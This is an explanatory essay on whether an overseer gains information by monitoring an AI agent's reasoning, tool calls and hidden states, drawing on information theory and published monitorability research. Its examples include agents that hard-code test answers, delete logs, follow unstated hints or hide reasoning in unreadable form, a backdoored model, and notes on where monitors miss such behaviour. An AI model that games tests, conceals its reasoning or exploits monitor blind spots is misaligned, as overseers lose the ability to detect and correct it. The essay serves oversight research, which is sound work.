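# Whether monitoring an AI agent's intermediate states adds information beyond its inputs and outputs

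## What an overseer can record of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act. The model specifies an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the model specifies no further actions. Companies use agents to write software, do research and operate other computer systems, often for long stretches without human involvement. A person or another system, called the overseer, still has to judge the work. The simplest overseer looks only at the task and the final result.

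Between receiving an input and producing an output, an AI agent writes out reasoning, calls tools and computes long vectors of numbers inside its network. An overseer can record these intermediate states and pass them to a monitor, a program (often a second language model) that predicts whatever the overseer wants to know. In October 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that uses all three kinds of state. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, small classifiers first screen the numbers inside the network, a model then reads the agent's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reviews the transcripts of anything that looks suspicious.

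The value of recording an agent's intermediate states is less clear. The agent produces these states from its input, so an overseer who knows the whole input may sometimes learn nothing new from them. If the overseer can also inspect the output, the intermediate states may be useful only for explaining it.

### From request to patch

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a convenient example because OpenAI has published details of how it works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a user who asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the code. Before passing this request to the model, Codex adds general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on which files and network connections the commands may access, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. All of this is part of the input,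 so an overseer who reads only the user's request sees a small part of what the model receives.

The model returns two items, its reasoning about the task and a tool call that runs the shell command `cat README.md` to print the file. Codex runs the command on the user's machine, appends the printed text to the input and queries the model again. In a large job, this cycle can repeat for hundreds of tool calls. The turn ends when the model sends a plain message, here one reporting that it has added the diagram. Bolin points out that a coding agent's primary output is often the code it has written or edited, so it makes sense to count both the patch (the set of changes to the files) and the closing message as final output. There is some overlap, since a tool call that edits a file is both an intermediate step and part of the result.

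An overseer of this run can log three kinds of record. One is the written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text the model writes before it acts or answers. How much of it an overseer can read depends on their access. Codex receives the reasoning as a short readable summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so a customer's log and OpenAI's log of the same run differ. The makers of the Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Claude 4 series release only summaries, so *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, left those models out when it compared the reasoning of models from several companies. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, so an overseer who wants the earlier steps has to save them before then. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has its reviewing model check internal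 Codex traffic at these points as well as at the end of each turn.

An overseer can record each tool call an agent makes and the text or error it returns. This is the plainest record because it contains what the agent did to its environment and what came back, without the model's commentary.

Hidden states, or activations, are the vectors of numbers inside the network at a given layer and position in the text. Only someone who runs the model can record them. Nobody can read them unaided, so overseers train probes, which are small classifiers that detect a particular property in the numbers. OpenAI's first screening stage consists of such probes, though internal Codex traffic skips it and goes straight to the reviewing model.

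None of these records is complete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, points out that the activations at one layer and the written reasoning each leave out part of the process behind a prediction.

### What the model samples and what it computes

The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the network computes hidden states layer by layer from all the text so far, then uses them to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given the same text, the same network computes the same hidden states and probabilities, apart from small rounding differences on real hardware. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

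The model samples its written reasoning, tool calls and closing message at random. Hidden states are not sampled, but they depend on earlier samples because the text they are computed from includes every token the model has already written. Tool responses come from outside the model. Printing an unchanged file gives the same text every time, while a web search may not. The patch is the result of running the sampled commands.

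Operators can switch off the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Guan and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind typically did so, but they themselves treat the agent as random. This matters to an overseer because two runs on the same request can produce different patches, one honest and one that cheats. Even an overseer who knows everything about the request cannot tell which patch the agent will produce, but may be able to tell from a log of the random draws.

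The model also uses its sampled text to compute. Within one pass through the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can reach the early layers only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the chain of thought as working memory. They argue that any sufficiently long chain of steps has to pass through the written text at some point, whether or not a person can understand that text.

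### Four questions about one run

An overseer may want to learn different things from such a log. The most immediate is what the agent will output, which matters while the run is still going and someone could stop it. Another is whether the output has a certain property, for instance whether a patch cheats on its tests. Guan and colleagues build cases for this from coding tasks that cannot be solved without cheating, such as one with an unachievable time limit. If the tests pass, the agent must have subverted them.

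Questions about what caused the output are harder to score. Guan and colleagues test whether a user's opinion swayed an answer by running the same task with and without the opinion, and they ask a monitor whether the opinion changed the answer. To find out which method a model used, they pick problems that have few valid solution methods. One problem is to calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its lifetime and the distance it covers. Experts listed three ways to solve it, and the monitor has to find one of them in the record of a correct answer.

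Finally, the overseer may care less about this run than about how the agent will behave with other users or in situations that it does not take for a test. Korbak and colleagues report that written reasoning has helped somewhat with this, because models that only pretend to have desirable goals often reveal the pretense in their reasoning, even in runs where they do nothing wrong. A single log is still weak evidence of how the agent will behave elsewhere, because it records only one sample of the agent's behavior on one input.

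An overseer can sometimes answer one of these questions from a log but not another. Guan and colleagues give an example in which a model answers a multiple-choice question with four options, and the prompt contains a hint, a line giving D as a Stanford professor's answer. Without the hint, the model guesses and picks D 25% of the time. With it, the model follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks D in 85% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25). Suppose one of these runs ends in D, and the written reasoning goes through the options without mentioning the professor. The overseer can see from the log that the answer matches the hint, but not whether the hint decided it. The hint decided the answer in 16 of every 17 runs that end in D (0.8 / 0.85), and the model guessed in the other one. If the reasoning reads alike in both cases, the overseer can't tell from the log which kind of run this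 was.

The missing evidence is in runs without the hint, but even those runs do not show whether the hint caused a particular answer. An overseer who knows only that the agent answers D in 25% of runs without the hint and 85% of runs with it can conclude that the hint accounts for at least 60 of every 85 D answers in the runs with the hint. That is about 71%, while the true share is 94%.

### Measuring what a record adds

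Write X for the input, Z for the intermediate state, O for the final output and Y for the target property, meaning whatever the overseer wants to know. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use these letters for the narrower case in which Z is written reasoning, and they assume an order of events:

X → Z, (X, Z) → O, (X, O) → Y

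The input X produces the reasoning, X and the reasoning together produce the output O, and the property depends only on X and O. This description fits the question of whether a patch cheats on its tests, but not the question of whether a hint decided an answer, because two runs with the same X and O can differ in that respect, as the runs ending in D do.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a property Y that takes each value y with probability p(y), it is

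H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

counted in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a foregone conclusion has 0, and a property that holds in a quarter of cases has about 0.81. Mutual information is the amount by which this uncertainty falls, on average, for someone who learns Z:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z),

where H(Y|Z) is the average entropy that remains in Y once Z is in hand. An overseer usually has the input already. The relevant quantity is then conditional mutual information, the further fall in uncertainty for someone who knows X to begin with:

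I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z).

This example uses invented figures and one of the coding environments from Anwar and colleagues. The agent sees two unit tests, which are small checks that its program must pass, but a third test is hidden. A run counts as cheating if the program passes both visible tests but fails the hidden one, for example because it hard-codes the expected answers. There are 200 runs, 100 on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones. The agent never cheats on the easy tasks, but it cheats in 50 of the runs on hard tasks. Its reasoning mentions the tests' expected values in 40 of those 50 runs, and in 10 of the 50 honest runs on hard tasks.

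Before looking at anything, the overseer has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether a run involves cheating. Knowing whether the task is easy or hard reduces this to 0.5 bits on average, since no uncertainty remains on the easy half of tasks and one bit remains on the hard half. Reading the reasoning as well reduces the average to 0.36 bits, since the overseer can now be 80% sure whether the agent cheated on a hard task. The reasoning therefore adds I(Y;Z|X) = 0.14 bits. The overseer's best guess is right in 75% of runs when based on the input alone and in 90% when based on both input and reasoning. Anwar and colleagues call this difference, here 15 percentage points, the uplift.

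If the overseer also has the patch and the hidden test, running the test settles the question (H(Y|X,O) = 0), so the same reasoning adds no information (I(Y;Z|X,O) = 0). The agent and the log are unchanged, but the baseline is now the input and output together instead of the input alone. Changing the target can matter just as much. For example, the hidden test does not settle whether a line in the instructions made the agent more likely to hard-code, and the reasoning may add information about that. The claim that intermediate states "add information" is therefore meaningful only when both the target and the baseline are specified.

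Published studies use different baselines, which is easy to miss. Anwar and colleagues measure uplift over a monitor that reads only the prompt. Guan and colleagues compare monitors that read the reasoning with an "action-only" monitor, which reads the tool calls, the tool responses and the final answer. They still find a gain, although this baseline is much fuller and already includes one kind of intermediate state. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a framework that breaks the monitoring of reasoning into five conditions, lists added value over action-only monitoring separately from whether the monitor catches harm. This separation is sensible because a monitor that reads everything may catch every bad patch without any help from the reasoning.

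### Definitions of monitorability

Mutual information measures everything an ideal reader could extract from the record, but actual monitors extract less. Researchers use the word "monitorability" for what a monitor can actually do. Guan and colleagues define it as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions. The property may be harmless, such as whether the agent relied on a particular hint, according to OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

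Under this definition, monitorability depends on both the agent and the monitor. An agent that reasons in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that does not understand French, even if its reasoning contains all the necessary information. The monitor only has to get the property right, so the definition does not require faithfulness, which is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

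To score a monitor, Guan and colleagues multiply the share of positive cases it flags by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because if an agent cheats in 1 of 100 runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. That monitor scores 0 on their measure, and one that flags runs by coin flip scores 0.25. In the example with 200 runs, a monitor that flags every run on a hard task where the reasoning mentions the expected values catches 40 of the 50 cheats and wrongly flags 10 of the 150 honest runs. It scores about 0.75 (0.80 × 0.93).

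The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, defines monitorability more broadly. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can establish what it does and whether it works as intended from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence they have. The definition doesn't specify a monitor or a property, so it would presumably cover investigators who piece together network logs after an incident. But measuring monitorability in this sense requires first choosing a property and a monitor, which leads back to something like OpenAI's version.

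AISI itself used narrower wording on the same day. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, refers to catching an agent when it does something undesirable. Detecting an agent's harmless reliance on a hint would demonstrate monitorability in OpenAI's sense but, on a strict reading, would be irrelevant to it in AISI's.

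## When the record adds nothing, even in principle

An overseer who can run the hidden test on the finished patch learns nothing about cheating from the agent's reasoning, however frank that reasoning is. The same is true of any target property Y and record Z that meet one condition. For someone who already knows the input X and the output O, the record is uninformative exactly when

I(Y;Z|X,O) = 0.

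In that case the probability of Y, given X and O, stays the same whatever the record contains: p(y|x,o,z) = p(y|x,o) for every x, o and z that can occur together. Statisticians then say that Y and Z are conditionally independent given X and O. If even one possible record would change the probability, the information is above zero.

The condition concerns an ideal overseer, who knows how likely every combination of X, Z, O and Y is and draws every inference that follows. Real overseers cannot compute many of these inferences, so a record may help them even when the condition holds. In that case the record only saves them computation, because it contains no information about the target beyond what X and O provide.

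### Records that follow from the input

Suppose an operator switches off the randomness in an agent that uses no outside tools. The network then always produces the same tokens for a given input, so the reasoning is a function of the input, Z = f(X). An ideal overseer who knows X and f can work out both the reasoning and the output before the run starts, so reading either one adds no information about any target.

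*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this argument to the hidden states of BERT, a language model that converts each word of a sentence into a vector. Other researchers had trained probes to read grammar from these vectors, such as whether "love" is the subject of its sentence ("love is blind") or the object ("greed can blind love"). A successful probe seemed to show that the vectors held grammatical knowledge.

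Write S for the sentence, T for the grammatical property and R for the vectors. The chain rule for mutual information splits what S and R jointly reveal about T in two ways:

I(T;S,R) = I(T;S) + I(T;R|S) = I(T;R) + I(T;S|R).

Since BERT computes R from S alone, I(T;R|S) = 0. The last term, I(T;S|R), cannot be negative, so I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R). This is the data-processing inequality, which means that computing on data can lose information about T but cannot create any.

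Pimentel and colleagues also assumed that no two sentences produce the same vectors. In that case the computation loses no information either, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They concluded that searching the vectors for syntax to measure information makes little sense, because the answer is known in advance. They accepted that BERT might make the information easier to extract, but mutual information does not measure ease of extraction.

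For an overseer who has the input X, the inequality is enough to show that the hidden states cannot add information, whether or not they preserve everything in X.

Randomness alone does not make a record informative about the target. A model might choose at random between two wordings of the same plan, with no effect on anything that follows. The overseer could not have predicted the wording, so the record contains one bit that X did not. But I(Y;Z|X,O) is still zero for any target unrelated to the wording.

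### Properties that the output settles

Some targets, such as whether a patch passes a hidden test, depend only on the input and the output. For these targets I(Y;Z|X,O) = 0, even if the agent samples its reasoning at random. The same can hold when the input and output leave some doubt about the target. A flaky test sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code, so the overseer can't be sure of the result even after seeing the patch. The agent's reasoning doesn't reduce that doubt, because it has no connection to the random failures.

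The same reasoning can be informative before the output exists. In the example with 200 runs, it gave 0.14 bits of information to an overseer who had only the input. For a target of this kind, the record serves as a forecast, which is useful because it gives the overseer time to stop the run.

A small change in what the overseer wants to know can make the record informative. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether the agent got the expected values by opening a file its instructions had put off limits. An agent that opened the file and one that worked out the values itself could produce identical patches, but the log of tool calls would show which one opened the file.

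### Hidden states and the text that fixes them

The argument about BERT covers the hidden states of a whole agent run only if the overseer has the complete text of the run, including the reasoning, tool calls and tool responses, because the input alone does not determine the sampled tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that in a decoder-only model, the design behind most current chatbots and coding agents, the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Since the complete text already contains the sampled tokens, an overseer with the network's weights (the numbers learned in training) can feed it through the network once and recompute every hidden state, apart from rounding differences.

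Anwar and colleagues treat hidden states (Z_L) as a second channel alongside the written reasoning (Z_T). They prove that giving an ideal monitor the hidden states as well as the text improves its accuracy by at most √(2·I(Y;Z_L|X,Z_T)). If the overseer knows the weights and the complete text, this mutual information is zero, so the gain in accuracy is also zero.

Few overseers have both the model's weights and the full log. A Codex customer has neither the weights nor the full reasoning, so that customer could learn a good deal from the hidden states. A team inside the company that has both the weights and the full log could delete its stored hidden states and lose only the computing time needed to regenerate them.

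### Inputs that the overseer cannot see

An overseer who reads only the user's request misses most of what Codex passes to the model. If V is the part of the input the overseer sees and W is the hidden part, the relevant quantity is I(Y;Z|V,O), which can be positive even when I(Y;Z|V,W,O) is zero. Suppose half of all runs include a standing instruction to prefer a certain software library, the agent would have chosen that library anyway, and the overseer wants to know whether the instruction was present. The request and the patch leave one bit of uncertainty, which the agent's reasoning removes if it quotes the instruction in every run that includes it and in no others.

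Written reasoning may omit such an instruction, but hidden states in theory always identify the whole input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved, for decoder-only models, a version of what Pimentel and colleagues had assumed about BERT. The proof treats the squared distance between the final hidden states of two different prompts as a function of the network's weights. Because the network is built from very smooth operations, this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have probability zero of landing in. It cannot be zero for all weights, because some weights always separate the two prompts. Ordinary training starts from random weights, and the paper also shows that it does not move them into that set. Different prompts therefore produce different final states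 with probability one.

Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The proof also assumes real numbers, whereas computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions, meaning two prompts with the same final state, and found none among about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions either.

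An algorithm has also recovered prompts from hidden states, working from left to right. At each position it tries candidate tokens until one of them, added to the text recovered so far, reproduces the recorded state. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in a layer. An agent's input can run to many thousands of tokens, so the experiment is better evidence that the states contain the prompt than that recovering it would be practical.

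*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to the model's output distribution, the full list of probabilities for the next token. In principle, an overseer who logs the exact probabilities could identify the hidden part of the input without access to the model's internal states. A single sampled answer is much weaker evidence because many prompts can lead to the same answer.

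### What caused the output

In the example of the professor's hint, some runs ending in D followed the hint and others were guesses, although the input and output were the same. A record can help here because X and O do not determine the target. It can add only a little, though, because the model followed the hint in 16 of every 17 runs ending in D, which leaves 0.32 bits of uncertainty. The reasoning would supply all 0.32 bits if it always revealed whether the model followed the hint or guessed, and none if it read the same in both cases.

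A stricter question is whether the answer would have been different without the hint. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio study questions of this form in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019). In their example, a trial shows that a medicine raises a child's chance of good health from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy, but we cannot tell from the trial alone whether the medicine made her healthy. The medicine may help two children in three and harm the third, in which case it certainly helped Ann. Or it may help one child in three and do nothing for the rest, in which case the chance that it helped her is one half.

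Let p₁ be the probability of the outcome with the cause present and p₀ the probability without it. When p₁ is larger than p₀, the probability that the cause made the difference in a case where both occurred lies between

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁).

For Ann the range is 50% to 100%. For the hint, with p₁ = 0.85 and p₀ = 0.25, it is 71% to 88%. The earlier figure of 94% is above this range because it counts every run in which the model followed the hint, including the quarter of them in which a guess would have landed on D anyway.

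Dawid and colleagues then ask how far evidence about intermediate steps narrows the range. They assume that the steps form a chain, that the whole effect passes along it, and that researchers know how strongly each step influences the next. Even so, positive evidence can narrow the range very little. If every link in Ann's chain works in the same way, observing an unlimited number of intermediate steps that all went as expected raises the lower limit only from 50% to 58% and leaves the upper limit at 100%.

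A record of intermediate steps can rule a cause out, but even a perfect run of positive evidence along a chain generally can't prove that the cause made the difference. Suppose a prescription is the only way to get a medicine, and the medicine cures anyone who would otherwise stay sick. If the record shows that Ann took the medicine, the probability that the prescription caused her recovery is two thirds rather than 100%, because she might have recovered without it. If the record shows that she didn't take it, the probability is zero.

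Similarly, if the log shows that the coding agent never opened a file, an instruction in that file did not shape the patch, provided the instruction had no other way of reaching the model. If the agent did open the file, the instruction may or may not have shaped the patch.

What an overseer learns also depends on where along the chain they look. Dawid and colleagues imagine 121 dominoes in a row, each of which falls with probability 0.995 if the one before it falls and 0.005 if it does not. Someone knocked over the first domino, and the last one has fallen. The probability that the first caused the last to fall is at least 0.461. Learning that the second domino fell raises this lower limit only to 0.463, because it was almost certain to fall. Learning that the middle one fell raises it to 0.501. If either is still standing, the lower limit drops to zero. The extra evidence therefore separates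 strong cases from weak ones, but the lower limit averaged over what an observer might find remains 0.461.

These results do not carry over directly to written reasoning, because the network can read the hint in the prompt while it produces the answer, so some of the hint's effect may bypass the text. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) considers steps that carry only part of an effect. An upper limit that accounts for these steps can be higher or lower than one that ignores them, so the paper recommends calculating both and using the smaller.

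An overseer can sometimes identify the cause without a record. If repeated runs show that the model never answers D without the hint, then p₀ = 0 and the lower limit on the probability that the hint caused the answer is 100%.

### Which agent is running

So far the overseer has known which network produced the record. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely candidates, which give the same output on every input but have different hidden states. An easy way to make such a pair is to swap two units inside a layer, along with all their connections. This leaves every output unchanged but swaps two numbers in the recorded vector. If the target is which candidate is running, the input and output leave one bit of uncertainty, and the record supplies that bit when the two numbers differ.

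This is consistent with the data-processing argument, even though each candidate computes its hidden states from the input alone. That argument applies only when the overseer knows the function f as well as X. Here the record depends on both the input and which network produced it, and the overseer knows only the input.

The extra bit does not help predict what this agent will do, because the two candidates always behave the same way. It would help if they behaved alike on every input tested so far but differently on some others, for example because one wrote insecure code when given a secret trigger phrase. An overseer who could tell from the hidden states which one was running would then learn something about future runs that no output so far had revealed.

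### Limits on the gain from reasoning

Anwar and colleagues use conditions of this kind to limit how accurate a monitor can be. In their causal graph, as before, the target Y depends only on the prompt X and the output O. Their ideal reasoning monitor knows how likely each output is, given the prompt and the reasoning. It averages over those outputs to find the probability of each value of Y, then predicts the most likely one. An ideal prompt-only monitor does the same without the reasoning. For the uplift δ, the difference in accuracy between the two, they prove that

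0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z|X)),

with the information measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.693 nats).

The uplift cannot be negative because an ideal monitor can ignore the reasoning. The upper limit comes from comparing the probabilities of the possible values of Y before and after reading the reasoning. The highest probability in one list cannot exceed the highest in the other by more than the sum of the absolute differences between the lists. Pinsker's inequality limits this sum to √(2·KL), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second list departs from the first. The average of KL over all prompts and reasoning is I(Y;Z|X). Since the average of the square roots of a set of numbers is never more than the square root of the numbers' average, the uplift is at most √(2·I(Y;Z|X)).

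The limit can be halved to δ ≤ √(I(Y;Z|X)/2). Both lists add up to one, so an excess in one entry means an equal total shortfall in the others, and no entry can differ by more than half the sum of the absolute differences.

Anwar and colleagues also calculate the minimum information needed to reach a given accuracy. For a yes-or-no target about which the prompt leaves one full bit of uncertainty, each additional percentage point of accuracy requires more information than the one before. Accuracy of 70% requires at least 0.119 bits, 90% at least 0.531, and 99% at least 0.919.

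A separate result concerns how closely the reasoning is tied to the output. In their graph,

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

The left side is everything the reasoning reveals about the output. The right side splits that information into what the reasoning reveals about the target and what it reveals about the output's other features. The proof expands I(O,Y;Z|X) in two ways with the chain rule, as in the argument about BERT, and uses I(Y;Z|O,X) = 0, which holds in this graph.

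Some dependence between reasoning and output is therefore necessary for uplift. If the reasoning contains no information about the output, the left side is zero, so both terms on the right are zero and the reasoning contains no information about the target either. But dependence is not sufficient, because all of it may lie in the last term. Suppose the reasoning reliably indicates whether the program will use a loop or recursion, each used in half the runs, while an independent coin toss decides whether the program cheats. The reasoning then gives one bit about the output and none about cheating. For the same reason, the training reward that Anwar and colleagues base on I(O;Z|X) can rise without making a particular property easier to monitor.

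Even information about the target itself may leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose an agent cheats in 30% of runs where its reasoning mentions the tests and in 10% of the others, and half of all runs mention them. The reasoning provides about 0.05 bits of information about whether the agent cheated, but the best guess for every run is still "honest", so the uplift in accuracy is zero. An overseer who can inspect only some of the runs would still catch more cheating, on average, by starting with those that mention the tests.

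All of these results measure uplift over the prompt alone. In this graph, the reasoning adds nothing for an ideal overseer who also has the output, because the graph assumes that Y depends only on X and O. Anwar and colleagues prove that an ideal monitor with the prompt and output is never less accurate than one with the prompt and reasoning, and that its advantage is at most √(2·I(Y;O|X,Z)). The advantage can be large only if the reasoning is compatible with several outputs and the target depends on which one the agent produces. In their example, the reasoning describes a correct recursive algorithm, but whether the program crashes depends on how the code written afterward passes a large matrix from one call to the next.

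The gain Guan and colleagues measured over monitors that already read the actions and answers must therefore have another explanation. Their monitors are language models, which are far from ideal, and some of their targets, such as whether a hint changed the answer, are not in the graph. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their graph applies when the overseer wants to know about the computation process or the model itself.

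### A plan that the agent usually follows

An invented example puts numbers on these quantities. An agent begins each run by writing down a plan either to solve the task properly or to hard-code the expected answers, each with probability 1/2. It then follows the plan in 90% of runs and does the opposite in 10%. The target is whether the finished program hard-codes the answers, which is clear from the output.

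Without the plan, the overseer has one bit of uncertainty and guesses correctly in half of the runs. With it, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits,

so the plan supplies 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats. This is the minimum that 90% accuracy requires. Accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9, an uplift of 0.4. The limit proved by Anwar and colleagues is √(2 × 0.368) = 0.858, more than twice the true value, while the tighter version gives 0.429. The unit matters here. Putting 0.531 into the formula without converting it to nats gives 1.03, which is useless as a limit because accuracy cannot rise by more than 1.

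An overseer who stopped every run in which the agent planned to hard-code its answers would prevent 90% of the hard-coded programs, but also 10% of the honest ones. Once the program is finished, the plan adds no information about whether it hard-codes its answers, because the overseer can see that in the program itself, even when the agent departed from its plan.

### When plan and act disagree

Now change the target to whether the agent did something other than what it planned. Suppose at first that the plan and the act are independent, each decided by its own fair coin. Someone who reads only the plan still faces even odds that the act will differ. Someone who sees only the act faces even odds that the plan was different. With both in hand, the overseer knows the answer for certain:

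I(Y;Z|X) = 0, I(Y;O|X) = 0, and I(Y;Z|X,O) = 1 bit.

The record is worthless before the output appears and decisive afterwards, which is the reverse of the previous example. It also escapes the rule that reasoning must depend on the output to be of use. The plan reveals nothing about the act here, so I(O;Z|X) = 0, yet it gives a full bit to an overseer who has seen the act. The rule does not apply because the target depends on Z directly, and the graph of Anwar and colleagues has no arrow from Z to Y. Without their assumption, the decomposition has an additional term:

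I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X) − I(Y;Z|O,X).

With the figures from this example, it reads 0 = 0 + 1 − 1.

The agent that follows its plan 90% of the time shows the same reversal. Its plan and act disagree in 10% of runs, whichever plan it wrote and whichever act it performed, so neither alone gives any information about whether they disagree. An overseer who sees only the output has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about this. Seeing the plan as well removes all of that uncertainty and raises the accuracy of the overseer's best guess from 90% to 100%. For the other target, the same plan from the same log adds no information beyond the output.

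The table gives the most that an ideal overseer can gain in each case.

| Target | Record | What the overseer already has | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Anything computed from the input alone | The input and the function that computes the record | None |
| Any | Hidden states | The weights and the complete text of the run | None |
| Whether the program hard-codes its answers | A plan followed 90% of the time | The input | 0.531 bits; accuracy rises from 50% to 90% |
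| Whether the program hard-codes its answers | The same plan | The input and output | None |
| Whether a hidden instruction was present | Reasoning or hidden states | The visible input and the output | All remaining uncertainty; 1 bit in the library example |
| Whether the model followed the hint | Written reasoning | The input and an output of D | 0.32 bits |
| Which of two agents with identical outputs is running | Hidden states | The input and output | 1 bit |
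| Whether plan and act disagree, when they are independent | The plan | The input | None |
| Whether plan and act disagree, when they are independent | The plan | The input and output | 1 bit; accuracy rises from 50% to 100% |
| Whether plan and act disagree, when the agent follows 90% of its plans | The plan | The input and output | 0.469 bits; accuracy rises from 90% to 100% |

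## What an overseer with limited computing power and few examples gains

An ideal overseer that has an agent's input, and knows how the agent turns that input into a log of intermediate states, gains nothing from reading the log. A real overseer may gain something, because it cannot work out from a long prompt the thousands of steps another model will take. It also has to learn how the agent behaves from a limited number of runs, and the log can sometimes help it learn more from each run.

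### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a version of mutual information for readers who can apply only certain prediction rules. Let V be the set of rules available to the reader. Each rule f takes a record z and returns a probability for every possible value of the target. V might contain all linear classifiers, for example, or all neural networks of a certain size. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is

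H_V(Y|Z) = min E[−log₂ f[z](y)],

where the minimum is over the rules in V, and f[z](y) is the probability that the rule gives to the true value y. A rule that gives the true value a probability of 1/2 every time scores 1 bit, and one that is always right and always certain scores 0. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a reader without the record. The usable information is the difference between them:

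I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

This equals the ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible rule. It reduces to the variance that a linear regression explains when V contains only straight-line predictions of a number, with normally distributed errors of a fixed size.

An encrypted message shows how far the two measures can differ. In RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, anyone who has the public key can turn plain text into its encrypted form. Someone with unlimited computing power could also go backwards and recover the plain text. Both versions therefore have the same mutual information with any target, such as the topic of the message. But a reader who has only ordinary methods for analyzing language gets almost nothing from the encrypted version. If M is the encrypted message and t is decryption, then

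I_V(t(M) → Y) > I_V(M → Y) ≈ 0.

Decryption has created usable information. It cannot create mutual information, by the data-processing inequality, because an unlimited reader who has M can compute t(M) and then apply whatever rule works on the plain text. The limited reader cannot run t, so V may contain the rule f but not the combined rule "decrypt, then apply f". The inequality still holds for any processing that the reader can carry out, meaning that V contains the rule "process, then apply f" for every f in V.

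Processing can have the same effect even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a configuration file contains two settings, each independently on in half of all runs, and an agent deletes its logs whenever exactly one of them is on. The monitor can only score each setting, add the scores and turn the total into a probability. No rule of this kind predicts deletions better than always giving a probability of one half, because each setting is on in half of the runs with a deletion and half of the runs without one. The file therefore has no usable information for this monitor, although it fully determines whether the agent deletes its logs. If the agent writes "the settings differ, so I will delete the logs" in those runs, a rule that looks for this sentence removes the whole bit of uncertainty. A monitor that can compare the two settings gains nothing from the sentence, because it can already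 predict the deletion from the file.

More computing power can therefore raise or lower the value of a record. It makes the sentence about the settings redundant, but an encrypted log becomes valuable once the overseer can decrypt it. A record can contain everything the overseer wants to know and still be unreadable to a particular monitor.

Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues define V so that the reader can always ignore the record. But it describes the best rule in V, and an actual monitor may follow a worse one and predict less accurately with the record than without it.

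### Testing a record against a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this measure to answer the argument about BERT with which Pimentel and colleagues had questioned probing. If someone gave every sentence its own number, those numbers would have the same mutual information with grammar as BERT's vectors do, but only the vectors would help a simple classifier. Hewitt and colleagues therefore questioned mutual information as the measure, rather than probing.

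They also changed how researchers compare a hidden state with a baseline, meaning whatever the reader already has. A common method was to train one probe on the hidden state φ(X) and another on the baseline B, then subtract one score from the other:

Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B),

where Perf is the probe's performance on new examples. This can mislead when the hidden state and the baseline are informative about different cases. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 runs. A monitor that reads only the patches catches 60 of them, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning catches 50, including 20 that the patches do not give away. The subtraction gives −10, as if the reasoning were worthless to someone who has the patches. In fact, a monitor that reads both could catch 80.

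Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]).

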